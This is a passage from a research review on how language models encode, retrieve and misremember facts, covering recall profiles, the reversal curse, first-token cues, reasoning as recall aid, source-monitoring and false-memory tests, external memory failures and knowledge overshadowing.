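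A model "encodes" a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage prompts with reasoning switched off. It "knows" the fact only if it correctly answers all four open questions without the passage. The researchers tested knowledge once with reasoning off and once with it on, and sorted each fact into one of five profiles.

Suppose a model names Paterson in six of its eight continuations of the passage. It scores 0.75, so it encodes the fact. On the open questions, it scores 0.875 and 0.75 when asked for the bassist, but 0.625 and 0.375 when asked for the band. Because the last score is below 0.5, the model does not know the fact without reasoning. If reasoning brings all four scores above 0.5, the profile is "recall with thinking". Otherwise, it is "recall failure". Had all four scores been above 0.5 without reasoning, the profile would have been "direct recall".

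A model that fails both passage prompts usually has an encoding failure. But if it passes all four open questions with reasoning, the profile is "inference without encoding", because it may have worked the answer out from other facts or made a good guess.

| Profile | Passes a passage prompt | Passes all four questions without reasoning | Passes all four with reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
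| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required | 72.2% | 61.6% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9% | 21.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, two leading models at the time, encoded 98.1% and 95.3% of the facts. The later GPT-5.2 encoded only 92.1%. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 25.8% of all the facts, and GPT-5 33.7%. With reasoning, these figures fell to 10.9% and 12.2%. (The paper's introduction gives the range without reasoning as 25–33%, but its results section gives 26–34%, which fits the detailed figures.)

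Small models have trouble mainly with encoding facts, rather than retrieving them. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, had encoding failures on 85.2% of the facts. Gemma 3 27B, from the same family, had them on only 23.1%, but without reasoning it failed to recall another 40.2% that it had encoded. A reference document would therefore help the smallest model most, while the larger ones would also benefit greatly from better retrieval.

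### How much of the gap the definitions create

The definition of knowing a fact is much stricter than the definition of encoding one. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two prompts, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and that the results were independent. It would count as encoding 99% of the facts but knowing only 66% of them, even though the passage had made no difference.

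Results for the same fact tend to be correlated, so the true distortion is probably smaller. A fairer comparison uses only the two questions that ask for the same name as the passage prompts do. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, so it missed about 17%. It missed about 35% when it also had to answer the reversed questions. By this fairer measure, retrieval failure is about half as common as the main result suggests.

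Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing Wikipedia's wording with everyday wording and found no significant effect. The tests compared overall success rates, so they would not detect a rewording that helped models recall some facts but made them miss as many others. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models miss stored facts mainly because users phrase questions differently from the source. The surrounding passage and the direction of the question mattered far more than the wording.

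Some apparent retrieval failures are grading errors. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before extra training and incorrectly after it, as judged by a program that required an exact match. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was in the wrong format or too wordy. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers. Calderon and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using a grader that accepts different wordings. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

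### Rare facts

In 10 of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the gap between obscure and popular facts was larger in recall than in encoding. The exceptions were the three smallest versions of Gemma 3. The study tested the usual view among researchers that models make errors about obscure facts because they never stored them. It compared facts from the least visited fifth of its Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points.

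This does not contradict Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once in the training data. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia as a source, and other websites may repeat what even an obscure page says. A private person's birthday may have neither advantage. A model could easily store the obscure Wikipedia fact in a form that is hard to recall, yet not store the birthday at all.

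The 95–98% figure applies to Wikipedia's opening paragraphs, not to everything people ask about. Models do much worse on SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be difficult. Gemini 2.5 Flash encodes 91.1% of the Wikipedia facts, but even with reasoning it answers only about 28% of questions correctly on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. Nobody has applied the passage test to those questions, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors are encoding failures.

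### Reversed questions

Models trained on a statement of the form "A is B" often fail when given B and asked for A, which researchers call the reversal curse. In the Wikipedia study, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but both reversed questions for only 74.0%.

The models' disadvantage on reversed questions disappeared in multiple choice with four options. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one direction.

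However, a model can also pass the multiple-choice test without a link from Bobby Paterson to his band. If "Love and Money" is among the options, a model that has learned to go from the band to Paterson can recall his name and match it to the one in the question.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found evidence that the two directions of a fact are separate. They trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*. Left-to-right training on this sentence has the model predict the film from the director, but not the director from the film. After ordinary left-to-right training, the models' accuracy on reversed questions was close to zero.

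The team then hid parts of the sentences and trained the models to fill them in. Accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities rose to 45.0% for a Gemma model and 86.4% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. It fell to zero again if the training never required the model to predict the name that came first in the sentence. Even in models that had learned to answer both ways, the internal activity for a fact was very different from the activity for its reverse. The researchers infer that the models had stored two entries instead of one fact that they could use in either direction.

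On this account, a failed reversed question may be an encoding failure. That would change the Wikipedia results considerably, because the larger models failed only the reversed questions for 40–50% of the facts that counted as unknown without reasoning. It also weakens an intuitive test for retrieval failure. A model that names Dorothy Hodgkin when asked who won the 1964 chemistry prize, but gives the wrong year when asked about her, may have stored the link from the prize to Hodgkin but not the link from Hodgkin to the year.

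The training experiments used small models and facts that appeared in only one order. Real facts often appear in many documents and in both orders, so large models may have more of the backward links than these results suggest. Reasoning raised GPT-5's success by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 points on direct ones, shrinking the gap from 9 points to 2. This doesn't show that the model has the backward links, because it could answer a reversed question by listing Scottish bands and checking the members of each, which requires only the forward link.

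### Whether the passage gives the answer away

A model that never stored a fact might still work out the missing name, place or date from the passage prompts, which contain about 100 words of context on average. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model that selected the facts to reject any that were easy to guess. They also kept reasoning off and required more than half of the graded answers to be correct. The smallest Gemma model passed the test for only 14.3% of the facts, so a weak model cannot guess most answers from the passages. But a strong model is better at both guessing and storing facts. A direct check would use passages about events after a model's training data ended, and Calderon and colleagues report no such check.

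The team's best evidence that the passage test detects storage comes from reasoning. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts that had failed the passage test. The category therefore predicted where reasoning would help, even though the researchers had defined it without reasoning, and a classification of errors needs this kind of evidence.

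This evidence is not conclusive, since a fact that is easy to guess from a passage may also be easy to guess after some reasoning. Facts that failed the passage test may also be harder in every respect, and the comparison did not match the two groups for popularity.

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training experiment that uses no passage. The team rewarded models for correct answers given without any reasoning, then tested them on different facts. They had removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the training could not have taught the answers. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, still rose from 30.2% to 46.4% on questions that people had typed into Google.

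To see where the new answers came from, the researchers had sampled 128 answers to each question before the training. The training corrected about 52% of errors when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in those samples, but only 6–13% when it had never appeared. So the reward mostly made an unlikely right answer the most likely one. This fits retrieval failure well, although some of the improvement could come from better guessing. The training produced no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the three main models started with only 4–5% correct, as expected if the models had never stored most of those facts.

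### Supplying the first token

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it if someone gives them its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models a similar cue by starting each reply with the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue. A model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might receive "P" and have to complete "Paris". The main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because the cue would reveal the whole of a one-token answer.

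On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of a model's errors, and more than 40% in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them. The cue also made some correct answers wrong, from 4.2% of them in Llama 3.1 70B to 37.2% in the smallest Gemma model.

The cue helps only when it is the right one, so the benefit doesn't come simply from getting the model to commit to an answer. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. The opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed the accuracy of the smaller Llama model by less than one point.

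A correct cue is also a clue, however. Someone who knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris from the letter P. To separate knowledge from clues, Sok and colleagues designed a crossed-cue control:

1. They took questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely candidates.
2. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a place. They matched the pairs so that, as far as possible, the model had given the right first token and its partner's about the same probability.
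3. They gave the model each question twice, once with its own first token and once with its partner's.
4. They measured how confidently the model continued, using the spread of its probabilities over possible next tokens.

If the cue helped only by giving away part of the answer, then when the correct answer is Paris, the model should continue "L" to "London" as confidently as it continues "P" to "Paris". Each token was the right cue for one question in a pair and the wrong cue for the other, so any effect of the token itself cancelled out.

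Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about as often after the wrong cue (78% of the time) as after the right one (74%), so whether a model follows a cue tells us nothing about what it has stored. Its confidence is more informative. Llama continued its answer more confidently after the right cue than after the wrong one in 66.7% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The other three models tested did so in 60.0% to 65.0%.

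These figures show that the models recognise some of the right answers they did not produce, but far from all. If Llama recognised the right start in some questions and favoured either start at random in the rest, a preference of 66.7% would mean that it recognised about a third. On the same assumption, Gemma 3 12B, at 60.0%, would have recognised a fifth. Many of the other corrections could be guesses from the first letters, so the proportion of errors that the cue corrects is not a reliable measure of the proportion that are retrieval failures.

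Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 16 times, with reasoning but no cue. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all the model's errors. The two methods largely recover the same answers. But one correct answer in 16 is a lenient standard, and more varied attempts are more likely to include a lucky guess.

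### Why the right answer loses

A model can give the right answer more probability than any other and still get the question wrong. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) describe a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Three of the possible first tokens began accepted versions of the name, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.24 ("Saint"), 0.13 ("C") and 0.12 ("St"). Together they had about half the probability, but the software chose the most probable token, "Mos", at 0.31.

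Across nine models, 16–47% of errors occurred even though the first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2. The share was highest in the largest models. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model chose a right first token and then went wrong, for example by answering "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Such cases are not strong evidence of a stored answer, because many names begin with "Adam" and a high probability for that token does not show that the model was retrieving "Adam Smith". Cases in which the model chose a wrong first token made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all errors.

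Sok and colleagues also tested whether a model could find the right first character without being given it. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting once with each of the 26 letters and ten digits. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64.2% of the questions, but using the model's own probabilities to choose among them raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. On questions where the model had originally begun with the wrong character, it usually continued the right one more confidently than a typical alternative, but it preferred the right character to its own wrong one only 39.9% of the time.

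This resembles the "ugly sisters", the wrong words that keep coming to mind when a person is looking for another. Sok's team and Calderon's both compare the behaviour of models and people without claiming that the mechanism is the same. A token is also a bigger hint than a first sound, since it averages three to four characters on the English questions. Llama also showed nothing like a person's certainty of knowing the word. Its own scores usually favoured the wrong answer, so a user could hardly rely on the model to indicate that it had the right one stored.

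### Why reasoning helps with one-step facts

Reasoning helps language models answer even factual questions that take only one step, such as who played bass in a band. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models that can answer with reasoning on or off, so that the stored knowledge was the same in both conditions, and sampled up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, the models gave at least one right answer to more questions, and the advantage often grew with the number of samples. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit noticeably more than simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a precise comparison.

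Reasoning helps partly because it gives the model more computation. Each token takes another round, so a longer text lets the model process the question more before it answers. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on the cleaned-up SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions such as who wrote a given book. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the improvement did not come only from switching to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA, the benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

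In one case, the model wrongly answered that the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019, but it gave the right year, 2018, with the long filler. The filler contains no information about Pennington, so it is much less likely than a passage or a first token to have hinted at the answer. This result is some of the best evidence that models store facts they fail to produce.

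Filler never matched real reasoning over the full range of samples, so the content of the reasoning must matter too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and deleted any statement that revealed the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to the model with reasoning switched off. The facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and worked better than filler of the same length. The researchers call this factual priming, by analogy with human memory, in which one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

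Their example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers supplied the list with the tenth king's entry removed. When they supplied filler instead, it named the seventh king. The case is not a pure example of recall, since a list of nine kings narrows the choice and the model only has to continue the sequence. But the model had to have stored the tenth name to continue it.

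### When the reasoning contains an invented fact

The model itself generates the facts that help it remember, and some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every fact in the reasoning behind each answer. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

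Difficult questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the team also compared different attempts at the same question. The gap shrank but did not disappear. This does not prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because something else in the attempt may have caused both. Inserting false facts into otherwise sound reasoning would be a stronger test.

The association is useful either way. Keeping only the attempts that contained at least one fact and no incorrect ones would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filtering requires a separate fact-checker, and a system that can already search the web might do better to look up the answer.

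Reasoning also helps less reliably in models without special training for it. When Calderon and colleagues told the Gemma models to think step by step, the models gave the right answer at least once on more questions, but the three larger versions gave it less consistently. Yang and colleagues found that the same instruction helped some models on some sets of questions and not others.

Even models with that training seem to have room for improvement. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), recall was 6.9% worse on average when the prompt forced models to skip their reasoning. Adding "think step-by-step" to their usual instructions improved recall by only 0.8%, but even a small gain from such a simple reminder suggests that these models, which are trained to reason mainly on mathematics and code, do not yet reason about facts as well as they could.

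## Human memory tests given to language models

Psychologists have standard tests for false memories and for confusion about where a memory came from, and several teams have given versions of them to language models. But people and models take these tests under different conditions. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), 100 people had three minutes to read a document, which the researchers removed before asking ten questions about it. A model that reads a list in a chat usually still has the list in its context window when it answers questions about it. Its errors are therefore mainly evidence of how well it uses text it already has, and much weaker evidence of what training stored in its weights.

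### Supplied words and a model's own words

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of whether people can tell what they perceived from what they produced. They ran it on six open models: Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, and four versions of Google's Gemma 3 (two sizes, each in two variants). Each trial presented a word followed by either a second word, which the model had to copy, or a blank, which it had to fill with a word of its own. The model also rated how related the two words were, judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and gave its confidence from 1 to 6.

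In the first experiment, the judgment came straight after the word, either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six models identified their own words 100% of the time. This score was easy to get, because the blank was still in the context and a model that always answered "internal" would also score 100%. Most of the models did lean towards that answer. Supplied words were harder to identify. Llama 3.3 identified 94.4% of them when it answered in one reply and 100% over four turns. The smaller Gemma, with 12 billion weights, identified only 47.9% over four turns.

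Some of these errors began when the model miscopied a word, before it judged any source. For example, a model told to copy "dream" from the prompt might write "night". The model produced that word itself, so "internal" is not clearly a wrong answer about its source. Ranjan and colleagues therefore recorded copying errors separately, as "reading hallucinations", and examined the source judgments for correctly copied words. They estimated accuracy on those words at 95% or more for four of the six models.

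The smaller Gemma's results show why it matters to separate copying errors from source errors. When the model gave all its answers in one reply, it miscopied 63.2% of the supplied words but identified the source of all 53 it copied correctly. When it answered over four turns, it miscopied only 10.4% but gave the right source for just 53.5% of the 129 words it copied correctly.

The second experiment added a delay. Each model completed 10 or 20 pairs before the source questions began, and each question showed only the first word of a pair. Across 72,000 judgments, the models correctly identified the source of 66.4% of the supplied words and 47.6% of their own. Copying errors no longer explained the failures, since accuracy without feedback was only 79.1% even for supplied words that the models had copied correctly.

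The "delay" was more text in the same conversation, not elapsed time. A simple program could have answered every question by searching the transcript to fill in the blanks. Some models may no longer have had the whole transcript, because the researchers left the context length at the software's default, and any session that exceeded it would have lost its earliest pairs. Otherwise, the models had the information but failed to use it.

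The gap between 66% and 48% does not show that models remember supplied words better. A model that always answers "external" gets every supplied word right and every word of its own wrong. One variant of the larger Gemma came close to this: without feedback, it misjudged all of its own words in 376 of 400 sessions. Psychologists separate such a bias from real discrimination with the measure

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

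where *H* is the share of its own words that a model calls its own, *F* is the share of supplied words that it calls its own, and *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. If *H* and *F* are equal, *d′* is zero and the model cannot tell the sources apart. Without feedback, *H* averaged 38.5% and *F* 23.7%, which gives −0.29 + 0.72, or about 0.4. Most of the models were close to zero individually. Llama 3.3 was the exception, at about 2.0 in the shorter sessions and 1.6 in the longer ones.

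Ranjan and colleagues also tested feedback by starting each new prompt with a message on whether the last answer was right. Accuracy on the models' own words rose from 38.5% to 56.7%, but accuracy on supplied words fell from 76.3% to 56.5%. Since the two kinds of word were equally common, overall accuracy stayed at about 57%. On average, feedback changed how often the models gave each answer without making them better at telling the sources apart. This is surprising because, during the first phase, the messages also included whether the previous word was a supplied one.

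Feedback affected individual models very differently. In the shorter sessions, Llama 3.3 improved to a *d′* of 2.28, while the smaller Gemma fell to −0.95, so it tended to give the opposite of the right answer. Feedback also multiplied the odds of a copying error by 3.7 in those sessions, and by more in the longer ones.

After the delay, the models' confidence in their judgments about who said what no longer tracked whether they were right. In sessions with both right and wrong judgments, average confidence in the two differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. The link between confidence and correctness was slightly positive without feedback and about as slightly negative with it, so the two nearly cancelled out in the average.

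People make these mistakes too. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying an experimenter's sentences, and later misattributed much of the material. In word-pair tests, people tend to mistake their own words for supplied ones, as most of the models did without feedback. But the causes seem to differ. Related words make the confusion worse in people because an associated word comes to mind with little effort and leaves few traces of mental work. In the models, relatedness had almost no effect on source judgments and slightly reduced copying errors in the first experiment.

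### Sources in a conversation and sources in training

Losing track of who said what in a conversation is a different problem from having no record of which training document a fact came from. Suppose a model guesses that Dorothy Hodgkin won her Nobel Prize in 1963 and, twenty turns later, attributes that year to the user. A person or a program can catch the mistake by checking the transcript, because the user never mentioned 1963.

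No such transcript exists for a year the model learned in training. A model asked where it learned the year may name an encyclopedia that contains the fact but was not its source.

Ranjan's experiments concern only the first problem. To study the second, an experimenter would need to control the training documents, put one fact in one document and a different fact in another, and ask the model which document each fact came from. A model could fail this test and still do perfectly on the word pairs. Ranjan and colleagues also leave open whether their results extend to factual material or to documents that a search adds to the context.

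### False memories from word lists

The best-known laboratory test for false memories is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) word-list test. In this test, people who have studied "candy", "sour" and "sugar" wrongly recognise "sweet", a related word, or lure, that was not on the list. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* notes that people accept such lures even when the experimenter has told them not to. It attributes the errors to activation spreading from the studied words to the lure, and to a failure to check what comes to mind.

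de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the test to six open models. One of their 12 lists includes "slumber", "nap", "yawn", "dream", "bed" and "snore", but not "sleep". After showing a model all the lists in one message, they asked about 168 words one at a time, and they repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt. People wrongly recognise about 70% of the lures from these lists.

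| Model | Lures wrongly recognised | Other new words wrongly recognised | Studied words recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The larger model in each family rejected almost all the lures. The smallest Qwen model had the highest error rate, but it accepted lures no more often than other new words, so it was inaccurate in general and did not show the human effect. Only the small Gemma and Llama models clearly showed that effect, and it was far weaker than in people.

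In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 120 words from eight lists. It recognised every studied word, whether the test came immediately or after some arithmetic problems. It also wrongly recognised 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other new words. Cao and colleagues describe this as highly consistent with the human effect.

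The two studies' conclusions differ more than their data. Both found that capable models reject the great majority of lures that fool most people. An 11.4% rate over eight lures is about one accepted lure per test, and it differs from the rate for other new words by only 6 points, so "highly consistent" is too strong. The results conflict on model size. Two small open models in Cao's study, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected every lure, while the presumably much larger GPT-4.1 did not. The studies used different models and prompts, which could easily explain this conflict. The lists are also widely published, so some models may have learned in training that "sleep" is a lure.

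### What a similar error rate can show

Cao and colleagues found a much larger effect when they tested GPT-4.1 on combinations of details. They gave it statements about invented objects and places with nonsense names, linking each object to between one and 20 places. They then asked about true pairs and about false ones that joined an object and a place from different statements. When the number of partners per item increased from one to 20, GPT-4.1's acceptance of false pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%, while its acceptance of true pairs went from 97.0% to 98.8%. This error is conflation of facts in the context window.

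People show a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues cite two human experiments. In one, people's acceptance of false pairs rose from 9% to 22% as the number of partners increased from one to four, while their acceptance of true pairs did not consistently decline. In the other, people also became worse at recognising true pairs.

Behaviour can help us choose between explanations that predict different patterns. In ACT-R, a well-known theory of human memory, a cue has less influence on any one memory when it is linked to many. The strength of each link is *S* − ln(*n*), where *S* is the maximum strength and *n* is the number of partners the cue has. Going from one partner to 20 lowers the strength by ln 20, or about 3.0, so the evidence for true pairs should weaken.

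Cao and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's evidence for a pair as the logarithm of P("old")/P("new"), which is zero when the two answers are equally probable. This measure rose from about 6.6 to 8.3 for true pairs, contrary to the prediction, and from −4.7 to about zero for false pairs. These results fit "global matching" theories better. In these theories, a person compares a test item with everything studied, so a false pair seems familiar if its parts have appeared often.

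The result is evidence against one account of GPT-4.1's errors and for another. A single matching error rate could not have distinguished between the two. The result does not establish that GPT-4.1 and people share a mechanism, because, as Cao and colleagues point out, theories with incompatible assumptions can predict the same memory phenomena.

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, argue that the link is much closer, and that biological and artificial memory fail in the same ways because both are subject to the same geometric constraints. They ran 24 DRM lists through an embedding model, a program that represents words and texts as points in space, with similar meanings close together. They counted a new word as remembered if it lay close enough to the studied words, and set the cutoff so that no unrelated word passed. The program accepted 14 of the 24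 lures (58.3%), compared with about 55% for people.

The experiment shows that similarity of meaning is enough to produce roughly the human error rate, without any failure of checking. It does not establish that similarity causes the errors in people, and a stricter cutoff would have produced a lower rate. Large chat models also represent similar words in similar ways, but they reject nearly all the lures, so a user could not have predicted their performance from the embedding model's or from people's.

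### The Moses illusion and confabulation

Unlike DRM tests, which use a list that the model has just read, the Moses illusion depends on knowledge from before the test. In this illusion, people answer a question about the animals Moses took onto the Ark without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people also accept a question about the famous line spoken on the moon when it names Louis Armstrong instead of Neil Armstrong. To count a model's error as the same illusion, the experimenter has to show that the model has stored the right fact, for example by asking it who took the animals onto the Ark.

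*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) asked models how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, along with new questions, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. The new questions matter because the training data probably contains explanations of the Moses trick. On a set of tasks that also included arithmetic puzzles, the paper found that earlier models made human-like errors, but GPT-4 no longer did.

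*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes a more informative test. Researchers asked ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, in which comic strip Snoopy is a black and white dog, replacing "dog" with "cat" or "mouse" in other versions of the question. People overlook "cat" more often than "mouse" because a cat is more like a dog. A model that also missed "cat" more often would seem to be matching meanings loosely, whereas one that missed both equally often might just be accepting whatever the question says.

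Both Moses studies tested models that are now several generations old. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three other illusions and found no consistent human-like effect. More recent work studies false assumptions in general. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines how a question's wording and the scenario's probability affect whether models accept a false assumption. However, a model may accept a false assumption because it never stored the truth or because it goes along with the user, and neither would be a Moses illusion.

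In *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation*, a thesis proposal in a University of Vienna journal with no results yet, Šardi and Repovš (2025) plan to compare people and models directly. They would give people and models ambiguous or misleading cues to long-term memory, and they expect models to confabulate more when prompts are vague. They use "confabulation" more broadly than clinicians do, applying it to models' coherent but false answers where training data was insufficient. They also plan to measure people's reaction times, which could show when people stop to check an answer, but a model's response time has no obvious equivalent meaning. A vague cue could produce a retrieval failure, a conflation or a fabrication, so the comparison will need a separate test of what each person and model has stored.

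### Memories that an experimenter can read

Some assistants save notes from earlier conversations in a store outside the model. An experimenter can open that store, which makes it possible to see where an error arose. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, did this for four such systems. Each one summarises a conversation, stores the summary, and later searches the store for notes to give the model along with a new question. GPT-5-mini, which answers the questions, also checks the process in order:

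1. If the store contains no trace of the fact, the error is a storage failure.
2. If a trace is there but an essential detail is missing, it is a summary failure.
3. If the full fact is there but the search did not return it, it is a search failure. Garg and colleagues call this a retrieval failure, but it has nothing to do with recalling a fact from the weights.
4. If the search returned the fact and the model still answered wrongly, it is a reasoning failure.

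In one example, a user said that a character named Thorne starts building clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The saved notes mentioned the figures and a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the model replied that he probably wouldn't but might tinker. The reply alone looks like weak reasoning, but the notes show that the error came from the summary. Human graders agreed with GPT-5-mini on the type of error in 98.4% of the cases they reviewed.

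Where an error occurred also helped predict what would fix it. Returning more notes improved results on tasks with many search failures but made little difference where the summaries had lost the detail. Saving whole conversations necessarily removed summary failures but made the right passages harder to find. Using a stronger model to write the notes helped little and sometimes made results worse.

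MemFail also found direct evidence of conflation. One stored profile described a woman named Yuki Tanaka, who is allergic to shellfish. If the user asked whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish, the model should have replied that it had no information about him. On such questions, GPT-5-mini sometimes replied that it did not remember the person and then gave an answer based on someone else's habits. This happened more often when the search returned more notes about other people. An experimenter can read the stored notes to identify the profile that supplied the wrong detail. This method requires listing everything in the store, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it may be harder to use when the memory is in a model's weights.

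## Evidence for conflation from training data

Experimenters who choose the text a model learns from can see which statement a wrong answer came from, even though they cannot list the facts in the model's weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with invented facts in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. One training set contained six short descriptions of events, each with a made-up location. Five of them, including one about a man called Leonardo Balada, gave the location as Dubai, and the sixth, about a company called Majorette, gave it as Istanbul. After training on sets like this, a model asked about Majorette tends to answer Dubai.

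Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing. It happens in three steps:

1. Two groups of training statements share some words. Here, all six begin with "Where was this event location?"
2. One group is larger, so the model learns a strong link from the shared words to that group's answer.
3. When a question concerns the rarer case, the model gives too little weight to the words that set it apart, and produces the commoner answer.

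In the formal version, *X* stands for the shared words and *a* and *b* for the words that distinguish the two groups. The training data contains *m* statements that pair *X* and *a* with the answer *Yₐ*, and a smaller number, *n*, that pair *X* and *b* with *Y_b*. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives *X* and *b* but answers *Yₐ*. The measure is a relative error rate,

*R* = *p*(*Yₐ* | *X*, *b*) / *p*(*Yₐ* | *X*, *a*)

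If a model answers "Dubai" to 90% of the Dubai questions and to 45% of the Istanbul questions, *R* is 0.5. If the distinguishing words have no effect on its answers, *R* is 1.

### Frequency, length and model size

Zhang and colleagues varied three factors. The first, relative popularity (*P*), is *m*/*n*, or 5 in the Dubai example. The second, relative length (*L*), is the length of the whole question divided by the length of its distinguishing words. When a model named Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea, the only distinguishing word was "singer", one token out of seven, so *L* was 7. The third, *S*, is model size.

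The team trained models on sequences of random tokens, so that nothing else in the data could affect the counts, and changed one factor at a time. *R* rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each factor. For popularity, the law is

*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P_c*)

where *α* and *P_c* are constants fitted to the results. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 therefore adds as much to the error rate as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The line must flatten eventually, because a model can do no worse than ignore the distinguishing words.

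An earlier study by largely the same team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the relative error rates for several degrees of imbalance:

| Model and material | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, invented dates | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, invented locations | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
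| Llama 2 7B, random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Pythia 410M, invented dates | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Pythia 410M, invented locations | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |
| Pythia 410M, random tokens | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% |

Imbalance has a large and consistent effect, but the effect of size is less clear. Within the Pythia family, the average error rate on random tokens was 77.3% for the smallest model, 78.4% for one nearly nine times as large and 82.1% for the largest. Much of the apparent effect of size comes from comparing models across families, which also differ in other ways.

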